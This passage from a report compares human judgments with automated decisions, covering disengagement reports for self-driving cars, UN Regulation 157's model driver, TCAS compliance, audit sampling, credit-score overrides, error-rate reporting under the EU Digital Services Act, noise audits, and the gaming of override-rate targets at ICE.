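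California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), its last annual announcement under the old rule, warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports were more useful for investigating individual events, because they described what happened in each one.

### Rerunning the drive without the takeover

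When a driver takes over, engineers can't observe what the car would have done, just as courts can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem. Engineers can rerun the car's software from the moment of the takeover, but courts have no equivalent test for a defendant.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo does it:

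1. Engineers give the simulation the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with what its sensors recorded. They use the software version that was driving at the time.
2. The simulation works out where the car would have gone over the next few seconds, and checks whether its path overlaps with the recorded path of anyone else.
3. If it does, the engineers replace the other person's recorded movements with a model of how people try to avoid a collision, because that person might have reacted differently to the simulated car.
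4. If the two still touch, the engineers estimate how severe the impact would have been.

The third step matters because replaying recorded traffic can produce false collisions. In Waymo's example, the car starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and keeps going. In the simulation, the car slows and the vehicle behind drives straight through it, because the recorded driver had no reason to brake. With the behavior model, the vehicle behind brakes in response.

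Waymo applied this to 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with safety drivers. It found that 29 takeovers, or about one every 210,000 miles, had prevented the car from touching something or someone. More than 99.9% of takeovers had prevented no contact, which implies more than 29,000 takeovers in all, or at least one every 210 miles. Waymo counted every time the automated mode ended, a broader definition than California's. The takeover rate is therefore more than 1,000 times higher if one counts all takeovers rather than only those that prevented a contact.

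The 29 simulated contacts are much closer to what a regulator wants to know, but "no contact" is a low standard. If the car would have passed ten centimeters from a cyclist, the simulation records no contact, even though most people would say the driver was right to take over. Waymo looks for near misses when it analyzes takeovers, but its published count includes only contacts.

The count also depends on how well the simulated people react. Waymo's published results used a model that gives one fixed response to each situation. Suppose nine out of ten drivers would have braked in time. A model of a typical driver avoids the collision and adds zero to the count, although the expected number is a tenth of a collision. Across 29,000 takeovers, small probabilities like this could add up. Schwall and colleagues say that probabilistic models could capture the range of human responses but are more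 complex. Waymo's behavior models are also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check them.

### What California requires now

California stopped requiring disengagement reports when new regulations took effect on April 28, 2026. The DMV's explanation is that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies have to report instead:

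| | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard braking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Car stuck in a traffic lane | No | Yes | If the car needs no backup driver |
| System failure after which a person took over | Yes | No | If the car relies on a backup driver |

Monthly reports on testing began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports on deployed cars were due by September 30. Since July, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for a priority review.

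Several of these are easier to compare than disengagements because they depend less on anyone's opinion. Hard braking, for example, means slowing by at least 3 meters per second, at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The same braking would produce the same count whether the safety driver was nervous or relaxed.

But the new reports contain less information about the gap between the car's judgment and a person's. A takeover now counts only if it responds to a system failure, which the regulations define as a malfunction that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. If a car with working equipment pulls out into a space that the safety driver thinks is too small, and she grabs the wheel, the company could reasonably conclude that nothing malfunctioned and leave the event out. Hard-braking data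 don't supply the missing information, because they don't compare the car's decision with a person's. Braking hard for a child and braking hard for a plastic bag look the same in the data unless someone reads the field for what triggered the braking.

Besides issuing suspensions, the California DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, and the weather its cars may drive in, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It has since barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after some of them drove through construction zones, CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV issued the order in response to specific incidents, not because a rate had crossed a threshold.

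### Writing the driver down

A regulator can write down how a good driver would respond and compare every car with that, instead of relying on whoever is in the driver's seat. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. Such a system must not cause any "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collision. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful" human driver could have avoided it.

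The regulation offers two models of this driver as guidance. One has a fixed delay. When a car in the next lane cuts in, this is what happens:

1. The other car moves more than 0.375 meters from the center of its lane. Anything less counts as normal wandering.
2. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 meters per second squared, which is an emergency stop.

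The model driver brakes only if the time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, is under two seconds. It never steers out of the way.

Suppose an automated car is doing 20 meters per second (72 km/h) and a car doing 10 meters per second cuts in front of it. The gap between them closes at 10 meters per second until the automated car brakes. The model driver would use up this much of the gap, starting from the moment when the other car leaves its wandering zone:

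| Stage | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.4 s | 4.0 m |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |
| Total | about 2.8 s | about 21 m |

If the gap was 25 meters, the model driver stops closing in with four meters to spare. The collision was preventable, so an automated car that crashed would violate the regulation. If the gap was 18 meters, the model driver hits the other car at about 24 km/h and the collision counts as unpreventable. (The regulation also allows for slightly harder braking once the two cars fully overlap, which would change these figures a little.)

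A machine that started braking after half a second would need about 14.5 meters, so it would avoid the collision at 18 meters. The regulation states that automated systems may be able to prevent some collisions that people can't. It requires a system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid, so the human model sets a minimum.

More than half of the 21 meters comes from the 1.15 seconds before braking starts. If a competent driver actually reacts half a second sooner, the threshold should be 16 meters, and the regulation excuses collisions that such a driver would have prevented.

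### Is the model driver competent and careful?

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested this on 38 real near-crashes. The events came from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers driving their usual routes. In each event, another car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the event and replaced the volunteer's braking with the model driver's response.

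The fixed-delay model braked in 34 of the events, and in 27 of those it braked later than the volunteer. The median difference across the 34 was half a second. The model crashed three times. There would have been 24 crashes if nobody had braked, so the model failed to prevent one in eight of the crashes that the volunteers prevented.

All three crashes involved cars that moved sideways quickly. People react faster to a car swerving into their lane than to one drifting over, but the model's reaction time is 1.15 seconds in both cases.

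The volunteers' record is perfect partly because the researchers studied only near-crashes. This probably matters little, because only three of the 685 events they started with were crashes. They also left out events in which distraction had played a part, which suits a comparison with a careful driver. But two thirds of the volunteers in the sample were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was probably no better than average. If so, a competent and careful driver should have braked earlier than the volunteers did, whereas the model braked later.

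The regulation's other model tries to anticipate. It first checks whether the other car would move into the automated car's path before the automated car had gone past:

side gap / sideways speed < (gap ahead + length of both cars) / closing speed + 0.1 seconds

If so, it calculates how dangerous the distance is and brakes in proportion, gently at first. The model had no crashes in the 38 events. It braked earlier than the volunteers in 28 of them, and more than two seconds earlier in five. It once braked for a car still two lanes away.

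The formula helps explain why. Suppose both cars are five meters long and the other car is drifting across a 1.6-meter side gap at 0.4 meters per second, so it would take four seconds to arrive. If it is 21 meters ahead and that distance is closing at 10 meters per second, the right-hand side is 3.2 seconds, which is less than four, so the model registers no risk. If it is 40 meters ahead, the right-hand side is 5.1 seconds, and the same drift triggers the next check. Most drivers would assume the other car was just wandering in its lane.

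A safety standard can be unfair if it relies on a model that brakes too early. Suppose a car wanders slightly, then swerves across two seconds later. A model that brakes at the first wobble avoids the collision, so the collision counts as preventable, even though a careful person would have seen no reason to brake at that point. Since the regulation lets people take guidance from either model, the same crash could be excusable under one and a violation under the other.

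### Surprise, and standards without numbers

Waymo instead models simulated drivers who respond when events depart from what they expected, within the limits of how hard a person can brake or steer. Their reaction time depends on the situation, because a sudden swerve violates a driver's expectations at once, while a slow drift does so only gradually. Schwall and colleagues say that Waymo calibrated these models on recorded human collisions and near-collisions.

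In the Phoenix study, the models represented other road users. Waymo has also used this approach to build NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict), a reference driver for its own cars. NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver, who sometimes looks at a phone. It also deals with the main fault that Olleja and colleagues found in the fixed-delay model. However, a company that builds its own reference driver has an interest in how well that driver performs.

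Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The UN regulation uses almost the same phrase, but the Act doesn't specify a reaction time. The Act's phrase comes from British driving law, where courts already judge people by whether they drove as a competent and careful driver would.

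The UN's work on wider rules for automated driving has moved in the same direction. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposed change to the guidance that describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept, independent of any particular technology. Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply the concept, taking national differences into account, and no approach would count as better than the others.

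This flexibility is understandable. A lane-keeping system on a highway faces a few kinds of conflict, while a robotaxi in a city has to deal with double-parked vans, cyclists and people waving it through, and nobody could specify a reaction time for each. But the fixed numbers in Regulation No. 157 had the advantage of being testable. Olleja and colleagues programmed them into a simulator and found that they were wrong. A general concept will be harder to prove wrong, and two manufacturers could satisfy it with quite different drivers.

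### Pilots who depart from the machine's order

In aviation, safety engineers sometimes reverse the comparison and measure the human's decision against the machine's. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If two aircraft get dangerously close, it gives the pilots an order, known as a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

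An airline can measure compliance from its flight data, because the recorder stores both the order and the aircraft's vertical speed. The system's designers assumed that after a first order to climb or descend, a pilot starts responding within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of a g until the aircraft reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. An analyst can compare the recorded flight path with the assumed one.

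Suppose an aircraft in level flight gets an order to climb. If the pilot responds as assumed, the aircraft reaches the required rate after about eight seconds and is about 460 feet higher 25 seconds after the order. If she takes ten seconds to respond, it is only about 335 feet higher by then, because each second of delay reduces separation by 25 feet.

A simple compliance rate would hide much of this. The slow pilot fails if the analyst checks the climb rate after eight seconds but passes if the analyst checks after fifteen. Pilots who ignore the order, climb too weakly or descend all count as noncompliant, but descending is by far the most dangerous because the other aircraft is probably descending too. Climbing much too hard is also a departure, since it can bring the aircraft close to a third one. A useful analysis would therefore report the direction, delay and strength of the response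 separately.

A collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on July 1, 2002 showed how much the direction matters. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same altitude. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS ordered them to climb and ordered the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

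The Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions from the controller and the collision-avoidance system, and international guidance at the time was not clear enough about which to follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization afterward stated explicitly that pilots must follow the system's advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and must never maneuver against it. Engineers also revised the software to reverse its advisories more reliably when one of the aircraft wasn't complying.

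Departing from a TCAS instruction is much harder to justify than overriding a fraud flag. A caseworker can be right to cancel a flag regardless of what anyone else does, but a pilot's maneuver is safe only in combination with the other pilot's, and the other pilot is following a TCAS instruction coordinated with the first. Even a pilot who can see another aircraft may be looking at the wrong one. Some departures are still justified, such as when a warning indicates that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground, so an analyst has to check for these exceptions before calling a departure an error.

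### A mode the operator doesn't know about

Pilots and drivers also make mistakes because they misunderstand what the machine is doing. In the early 2000s, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal method for finding these misunderstandings before anyone gets hurt. It compares a written description of how the machine behaves with one of how its operator believes it behaves, based on the manual, the training and the display.

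Each description lists states and the events that move the machine from one to another. The analyst starts both descriptions in the same state, applies every possible sequence of events to both, and records each pair of states they can reach. The analyst also has to decide which differences matter for the operator's task. The design has a fault if the operator can believe the machine is in one kind of state while it is in another, and the difference matters.

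According to the manual for an invented cruise control, the system is either on or off, the button turns it on, and the brake turns it off. In fact, the brake only puts it on standby, and it resumes its old speed when the car next goes above 40 km/h. Nothing on the dashboard shows this.

| Event | Driver believes | Machine's real state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Off | Off |
| Driver presses the button at 100 km/h | On | On |
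| Driver brakes for an exit | Off | Standby |
| Driver speeds up to 45 km/h in town | Off | On, returning to 100 km/h |

After the driver brakes, her belief is wrong but harmless, because the cruise control isn't affecting the car's speed in either case. In the last row, her wrong belief is dangerous. A test driver who always stayed on the highway and never braked would miss the fault, but the formal comparison is certain to find it because it covers every sequence.

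The analyst can also use the comparison to find remedies. The manufacturer could make the brake turn the system off completely, or it could show "standby" on the dashboard and explain in the manual when the system resumes. The analyst can then rerun the comparison with the new descriptions to see whether any dangerous pairs remain.

The method shows that a misunderstanding is possible but not how often it will happen. It also assumes that the operator believes the manual, but real drivers may never have read it. And it needs a description of the machine that is complete and small enough to search. This is realistic for the modes of an autopilot or a cruise control, but nobody can write one for everything a large language model might do.

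### Why these gaps are easier to measure

All of these methods benefit from a narrow task. The fixed-delay driver only determines when to brake, and TCAS only deals with aircraft that are too close. The reasons-based scores for overtaking a cyclist, by contrast, required weighing several people's interests against one another.

Safety engineers can also check judgments against physical outcomes. When the model driver and the volunteers differed on when to brake, the reconstructed crashes showed that the model had sometimes been too late. The most useful references are written down, in a regulation, a design assumption or a list of states, so that other people can test them. For the disengagement rate, the weakest of the measures, the reference was whatever the safety driver felt was necessary that day.

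A benefits agency could meet some of these conditions for part of its work. It could write down that a competent caseworker who has only a quarterly wage total calls the employer before alleging fraud. It could then test its software against that rule and check the rule against later payroll records.

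## How do auditors and supervisors measure the gap?

Financial auditors have long used samples to check whether people follow a written rule. If a company requires a manager's approval for every payment over $10,000, its auditor takes a sample of these payments and counts the ones without an approval. An auditor could test the benefits agency's rule about calling the employer in the same way.

### Fifty-nine clean cases

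Many countries base this kind of test on International Standard on Auditing 530. In the edition published by Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, the auditor sets a tolerable rate of deviation and then seeks assurance that the true rate is no higher. The US counterpart for listed companies is the PCAOB's *AS 2315*. At the benefits agency, the test would go like this:

1. Define a deviation. Here it is a fraud finding based on a quarterly wage total, with no record of a call to the employer.
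2. Set the tolerable rate, say 5%, and the confidence level, say 95%.
3. Draw a random sample of the year's fraud findings that rest on quarterly totals.
4. Check each file and count the deviations.
5. Calculate the upper confidence limit. At 95% confidence, this is the true rate at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of containing so few deviations.
6. If the limit is above the tolerable rate, stop relying on the rule and examine more of the fraud findings directly.

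When the sample contains no deviations, the calculation is short:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/number of cases)

For 59 cases this gives 4.95%, and for 58 slightly more than 5%, so the American accountants' table reproduced by Patron Accounting (2026) lists 59 cases for a tolerable rate of 5%. It lists 29 cases for a rate of 10% and 14 for 20%.

| Cases checked | Deviations found | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
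|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.95% |
| 59 | 1 | 7.8% |
| 59 | 2 | 10.3% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 299 | 1 | 1.6% |

One deviation in a sample of 59 is an observed rate of 1.7%, but the agency fails a 5% test because the sample is too small to rule out a true rate of nearly 8%.

A sample can make a control look better or worse than it is. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the standard, treats the first error as more serious because it can lead to a wrong audit opinion, while the second usually just creates more work. But the extra work can be considerable. If staff skip the call in only 1% of cases, a sample of 59 will contain at least one deviation 45% of the time.

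The PCAOB has told auditors to consider the likely deviation rate as well as the tolerable one when they choose a sample size. With 181 cases, an auditor can accept up to four deviations and keep the upper limit on the deviation rate just under 5%. An agency with a true rate of 1% would then pass about 96% of the time.

A larger sample doesn't help if the evidence is misleading or the auditor misreads it. For example, a caseworker who types "called employer" without making the call will still pass the audit.

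The auditor can go further and decide each sampled claim again from the file, without looking at the software's answer. Her decisions are then blind judgments, and the deviation rate becomes a rate of disagreement between her and the software, with an allowance for chance. This takes much longer than looking for a note about a phone call, but the quicker test shows only whether the agency followed its rule. If Michigan's instructions were to divide quarterly wages by thirteen, an auditor who checked the software against them would have found no deviations in 59 cases or in any larger sample.

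### Rare errors that do serious harm

A tolerable deviation rate of 5% can make sense in a financial audit because skipping a control often does no damage by itself. Many payments made without approval are legitimate, and the auditor has other tests for finding those that aren't. When software accuses people of fraud, a deviation may directly harm the person accused, and a 5% rate across a million decisions could harm 50,000 people.

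Lower limits require much larger samples to test. A limit of 1% requires 299 cases without an error, 0.1% requires 2,995, and 0.01% requires about 30,000. The same arithmetic makes it slow to prove a self-driving car safe. If the software wrongly accuses one claimant in 1,000, a sample of 59 has a 94% chance of containing no such case, so an agency that decides a million claims a year could easily pass its audit while falsely accusing 1,000 people.

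Auditors would do better to divide the cases into groups with similar characteristics, which they call stratification, and look in the groups where errors are likely. Suppose 5,000 claims came from people who lost their jobs in the middle of a quarter and whose employers reported only quarterly totals, and all 1,000 victims are among them. The error rate in that group is 20%, so a sample of 14 claims has a 96% chance of including at least one victim. But someone has to suspect this group before drawing the sample.

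Auditors also need to interpret a single deviation differently when software made the decision. Under the auditing standard, a deviation is an anomaly if it demonstrably doesn't represent the rest, such as a clerk's mistake on a day when the phones were down. But a conventional program that mishandles one claim will mishandle every claim with the same relevant features. An auditor who finds such an error should search the whole caseload for other claims with those features.

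Searching every case may take little effort, because a computer can check each one against any rule precise enough to program. Auditors need samples mainly where a person has to make a judgment. Language models are harder to audit this way, because the same model can produce different decisions on the same claim.

### Overriding a credit score

Banks have decades of experience with comparing their staff's decisions with a model's. A credit scoring model gives each loan applicant a score, and the bank sets a cutoff. A loan officer can approve someone below the cutoff (a low-side override) or decline someone above it (a high-side override). The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the regulator of US national banks, recommended these formulas:

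low-side override rate = approvals below the cutoff / applicants below the cutoff

high-side override rate = declines above the cutoff / applicants above the cutoff

A hypothetical bank has 10,000 applicants and a cutoff score of 210. Its officers decline 350 of the 7,000 applicants above the cutoff and approve 300 of the 3,000 below it. The high-side override rate is 5% and the low-side rate is 10%. If the bank divided the low-side approvals by all applicants instead, it could report a low-side rate of 3%.

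Some banks also lowered their reported override rate by sending applicants in a middle band of scores, such as 190 to 210, to an analyst and leaving all of them out of the calculation. If 1,000 of the applicants in the example were in that band, including 250 of the 300 low-side approvals, the reported rate would fall from 10% to 2.5%. The OCC considered this inappropriate and recommended using the upper end of the band as the cutoff.

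The OCC also expected banks to record why officers overrode the model. An officer might be applying a special bank policy, using information that isn't in the model (such as the applicant's large deposits at the bank), or following a "gut feeling". Tracking the results separately for each reason could show that the extra information was valuable and the gut feelings were not.

The records can also help reveal discrimination. If officers approve white applicants who score 200 and decline equally qualified Black applicants with the same score, the score can't account for the difference. OCC examiners looked for this kind of pattern.

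In later guidance, the OCC (2011) told banks to analyze how overrides performed. It warned that a model often needs revision if its override rate is high or if overrides consistently improve its results.

On April 17, 2026, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded both the 1997 and the 2011 guidance, and the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a replacement. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention overrides. It still describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes as part of sound validation, but banks will not face supervisory criticism just for failing to follow the guidance.

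The replacement doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, though the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of both. Its definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so a bank that averaged quarterly wages, as Michigan did, would not have been using a "model".

European rules are much more specific. Banks in the EU can use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, and the EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment of defaulted assets* (2017), which are still in force, cover the overrides. (PD is the probability of default, and LGD is the share of a loan that the bank loses after one.) The EBA, the EU's banking authority, expects a bank to:

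- record the size of each override, the reason, the date, and who made and approved it;
- set a maximum override rate for each model, and act if overrides exceed it;
- limit overrides that make a borrower look safer, but not those that make a borrower look riskier;
- check how the overridden loans perform, and whether the ratings predict better before or after overrides.

It makes sense to treat the two directions unequally because a bank that rates its borrowers as safer can generally hold less capital, which gives it a motive to override in that direction. These rules come close to a full governance metric, with a reference, a threshold and a duty to act, but they are weakened by letting each bank choose its own threshold.

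### Who was right about the loan?

Loan decisions are easier to check than most caseworker decisions because borrowers eventually repay or default. Suppose loan officers approve 300 applicants who scored below the model's cutoff, and 45 of them (15%) default. That is below the 25% the model predicted for applicants with those scores, but above the 10% beyond which the bank loses money.

The officers did know something useful, since they picked borrowers who were considerably safer than others with the same scores. But they were still wrong to approve these borrowers as a group, because the loans lost money. The bank should find out what the officers were noticing and add it to the model, and approve fewer of these applicants in the meantime. It could not have reached either conclusion from a simple count of overrides.

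The evidence takes time to collect because a borrower's creditworthiness may not become apparent for 18 to 24 months, as the OCC noted in 1997. *Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) points out that when an officer upgrades a borrower who then defaults, the officer may just have been unlucky, and that only a significant number of such cases would show a bias.

High-side overrides raise the same selective labels problem as bail decisions, because nobody can see whether the 350 declined applicants would have repaid a loan. The bank could approve a small random share of the applicants its officers want to decline, or check whether declined applicants later repaid other lenders. Without some check like these, the bank will learn only about the loans its officers were wrong to approve.

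Evidence is mixed on whether loan officers improve on models. Tasche cites a 2012 study by Brown and others, which found that loan officers' widespread use of discretion may not make assessments more accurate. Tasche adds that most banks in the study were not subject to the international minimum standards for banks that use their own rating models, which may help explain the result.

Tasche, who then worked at Britain's financial regulator, also proposed a way to decide how many overrides are too many. If overrides exist to correct wrong ratings, the model's error rate is an upper limit on the share of ratings a bank should need to override. To estimate the error rate, the bank divides the model's grades into "safe" and "risky" and counts the borrowers placed in the wrong group.

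In a simplified example, 50 of 1,000 borrowers default. A weak model flags 200 borrowers as risky, including 25 of the defaulters. It is wrong about 175 borrowers who repay and 25 who default, or 20% of all borrowers. A stronger model flags 60, including 40 of the defaulters, and is wrong about 3%. An override rate of 10% would be below the weak model's error rate but above the stronger model's, which would suggest that reviewers of the stronger model were doing more than correcting ordinary errors.

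Setting the limit this way is more principled than picking 10% because it sounds reasonable. But the limit is loose, since nobody can tell in advance which borrowers will default, and it depends on the bank's cutoff between safe and risky. A useless model that rated every borrower safe would be wrong about only 5% of them. A bank can also stay under the limit even if every rating it overrides was correct, so it still has to track how the loans perform.

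Comparing actual default rates with the ratings before and after overrides can show that the actual rate falls between the two predictions. A question submitted to the EBA describes borrowers who default less often than the model's original grades imply but more often than their grades after overrides imply. If the model predicted a 3% default rate, officers lowered it to 1%, and 2% of borrowers defaulted, the model was too pessimistic and the officers too optimistic. The EBA answered that banks should take overrides into account when they match predicted default rates to long-run experience.

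### A legal duty to publish an error rate

Few laws require organizations to tell the public how often their automated decisions are wrong. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, comes closest. Article 15 requires companies to publish reports on their content moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of the automated tools they use. Very large platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language.

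Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect the data for a common, machine-readable template. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, they must break figures down by type of content, country and month. They must also give the share of decisions made with full or partial automation, indicators of accuracy, and the number of complaints after which they upheld or reversed a decision. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport*, published in February 2026, has separate data files for appeals and for automated tools.

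The European Commission says the template makes it easy to compare how many moderation decisions platforms take on matters such as scams or the protection of minors. Comparing their error rates is much harder because Article 15 doesn't define an error. A platform could count one when it reverses a decision on appeal, or when a person reviews the post afresh and disagrees.

Suppose a platform's software checks 100 million posts and removes one million of them. It removes 100,000 by mistake and leaves up 200,000 that break the rules. Users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 15,000 posts. The platform could truthfully publish any of these figures:

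| Definition of the error rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Posts restored on appeal, as a share of all removals | 1.5% |
| Posts restored on appeal, as a share of appeals | 30% |
| Wrong removals, estimated by fresh review of a random sample | About 10% |
| Wrong decisions of either kind, as a share of all posts checked | 0.3% |

The highest figure is 100 times the lowest, although the software is the same.

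Appeals are a poor measure of error because users decide whether to appeal. Someone who loses a business account will probably appeal, while someone whose joke about the weather is removed may not bother. If a platform makes its appeals form harder to find, its measured error rate (successful appeals as a share of removals) will fall. The person who hears the appeal may also know what the software decided, in which case the second judgment isn't blind.

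Fresh review of a random sample is better, provided that the reviewers don't see the software's decision and the platform doesn't manipulate the sample. The sample should also include posts that the software left up, since removals alone can't reveal harmful posts that the software missed. The auditors' arithmetic also applies to the smaller languages. If reviewers check 59 removals in Maltese and find one mistake, the true error rate could be nearly 8%. Platforms should publish the sample size and the upper limit along with the error rate.

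Under the Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute with a platform to an independent body, which gives outsiders one way to check the platform's decisions. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. The users in these disputes cared enough to pursue them, and many probably had a good case, so the 52% is not an error rate for all platform decisions.

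The disputes also vary in kind. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe handles cases from six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, about removed posts, suspended accounts and posts that users think a platform should have taken down. A single reversal rate would combine decisions that were too strict with decisions that were too lenient, and people may have made some of those decisions without any software.

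Researchers can also look for changes over time. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses the number of user appeals and their success rate to examine whether a jump in Meta's enforcement meant that its systems had started removing posts that broke no rules. This is a sensible check, but a higher success rate could also mean that the appeal reviewers had become more lenient.

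Another approach is to compare a platform's disclosures with one another. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) does this for Instagram, treating inconsistencies as possible signs of misreporting or a failure of governance. The Act requires platforms to submit a statement of reasons for individual moderation decisions to a public database, which gives researchers plenty of material. But the statements don't include the posts, so outsiders can't decide the cases again as an auditor would. A platform's numbers could also be consistent but based on a lenient definition of error.

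The Act also sets no maximum error rate. A platform that reported an error rate of 10% would have met its duty to publish, and the rate alone would have no legal consequences.

### Measuring people against one another first

All of these comparisons are harder to interpret if the people disagree among themselves. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend that organizations measure this disagreement with a noise audit, in which several professionals independently judge the same realistic cases.

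In one study at an insurance company, underwriters set premiums for the same customers. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between the two premiums by their average. Executives had expected differences of about 10%, but the median was 55%, which is the difference between premiums of $10,000 and $17,600. A customer's premium therefore depended heavily on which underwriter handled the file.

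Auditors can run a noise audit without knowing the right answers. If two underwriters price the same risk at $10,000 and $17,600, at least one of them is wrong. This makes noise audits useful for decisions that can't be checked against a later outcome.

It can also show what kind of disagreement an agency has. Suppose three caseworkers set penalties, in weeks without benefits, for the same two late reports:

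| | Ana | Ben | Cho | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Second report | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Ana is more lenient than the others on average. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call differences in average severity "level noise". Ben and Cho are equally severe on average, but Ben is harsher on the first report and Cho on the second. This is "pattern noise", which arises when people react differently to particular cases.

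Level noise and pattern noise can be added as variances. For each report, the average squared distance from the mean penalty is 2.67. Level noise accounts for 2 of this and pattern noise for 0.67, so Ana's leniency explains three quarters of the disagreement. A standard scale of penalties might correct her leniency, but Ben and Cho need to discuss which facts make a late report serious.

Some credit models learn from labels that depend on human judgment, such as whether a borrower is unlikely to pay. As a bank supervisor, the ECB (2026) already expects banks, similarly, to check regularly for systematic differences in how people label these cases. A bank that compared only each person's average would notice that Ana differs but find no difference between Ben and Cho.

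A noise audit measures how much caseworkers disagree, so it will miss a prejudice they all share. People may also take less care over invented cases than real ones. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein suggest having managers approve the cases as realistic beforehand, which makes it harder for them to dismiss an embarrassing result.

An agency should measure how often its caseworkers disagree with each other before it compares any of them with software, whether it reports the comparison as a disagreement rate or as kappa. Suppose each caseworker gets 10% of yes-or-no claims wrong, and their mistakes are independent. Any two caseworkers will disagree on 18% of claims, and software that is always right will disagree with each of them on 10%. If the agency required software to disagree with one caseworker on no more than 5% of claims, it would reject the software that is always right and accept software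 that repeated all of that caseworker's mistakes.

The noise audit also has to take place before caseworkers start using the software. After a year of seeing its recommendations, they may agree with one another mainly because they have all learned to agree with the software.

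## What happens when the gap becomes a target?

An agency that rewards its managers for a small gap between caseworkers and software may get one without any improvement in its decisions. Suppose the two disagree on 80 of 1,000 claims, and the head of the office gets a bonus if the disagreement rate falls below 5%. She has four ways to earn it:

- Change the machine, so that it recommends whatever caseworkers were already deciding.
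- Press the caseworkers to follow the machine.
- Choose the cases, by leaving out the kinds of claim that cause most of the disagreements.
- Redefine the reference, for example by using reviewers who have already seen the software's answer.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) describes the general problem that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The first three methods have all come up in real programs, though one company disputes the account of what it did. The fourth can happen unintentionally.

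### Changing the machine

Since 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a risk assessment tool to recommend whether to detain or release people it has arrested. Officers and supervisors can record that they disagree with a recommendation, and supervisors can override it.

*The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) analyzed 1.4 million of these cases from 2012 to 2016. The Obama administration had hoped the tool would nudge officers toward less punitive decisions, but officers often objected, especially when it rated someone low risk. The administration responded by adding, deleting and reweighting risk factors to reduce the objections. ICE went through 19 versions of the tool in about four years.

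The override rate fell from nearly 22% of the tool's decisions in its first year to 7.6% after changes in 2014, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. But Koulish and Calvo found that the number of people rated a low security risk also dropped sharply, so the tool was producing fewer of the ratings that officers disliked. In 2015, the DHS Office of Inspector General called the tool "not effective in determining which aliens to release" in *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)*.

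It can be sensible to revise a model because experts keep overriding it, provided someone checks whether the experts were right. ICE could have checked whether the people its officers wanted to detain missed hearings or committed crimes after release. Vice notes that a lack of follow-up data made the tool's accuracy difficult to determine.

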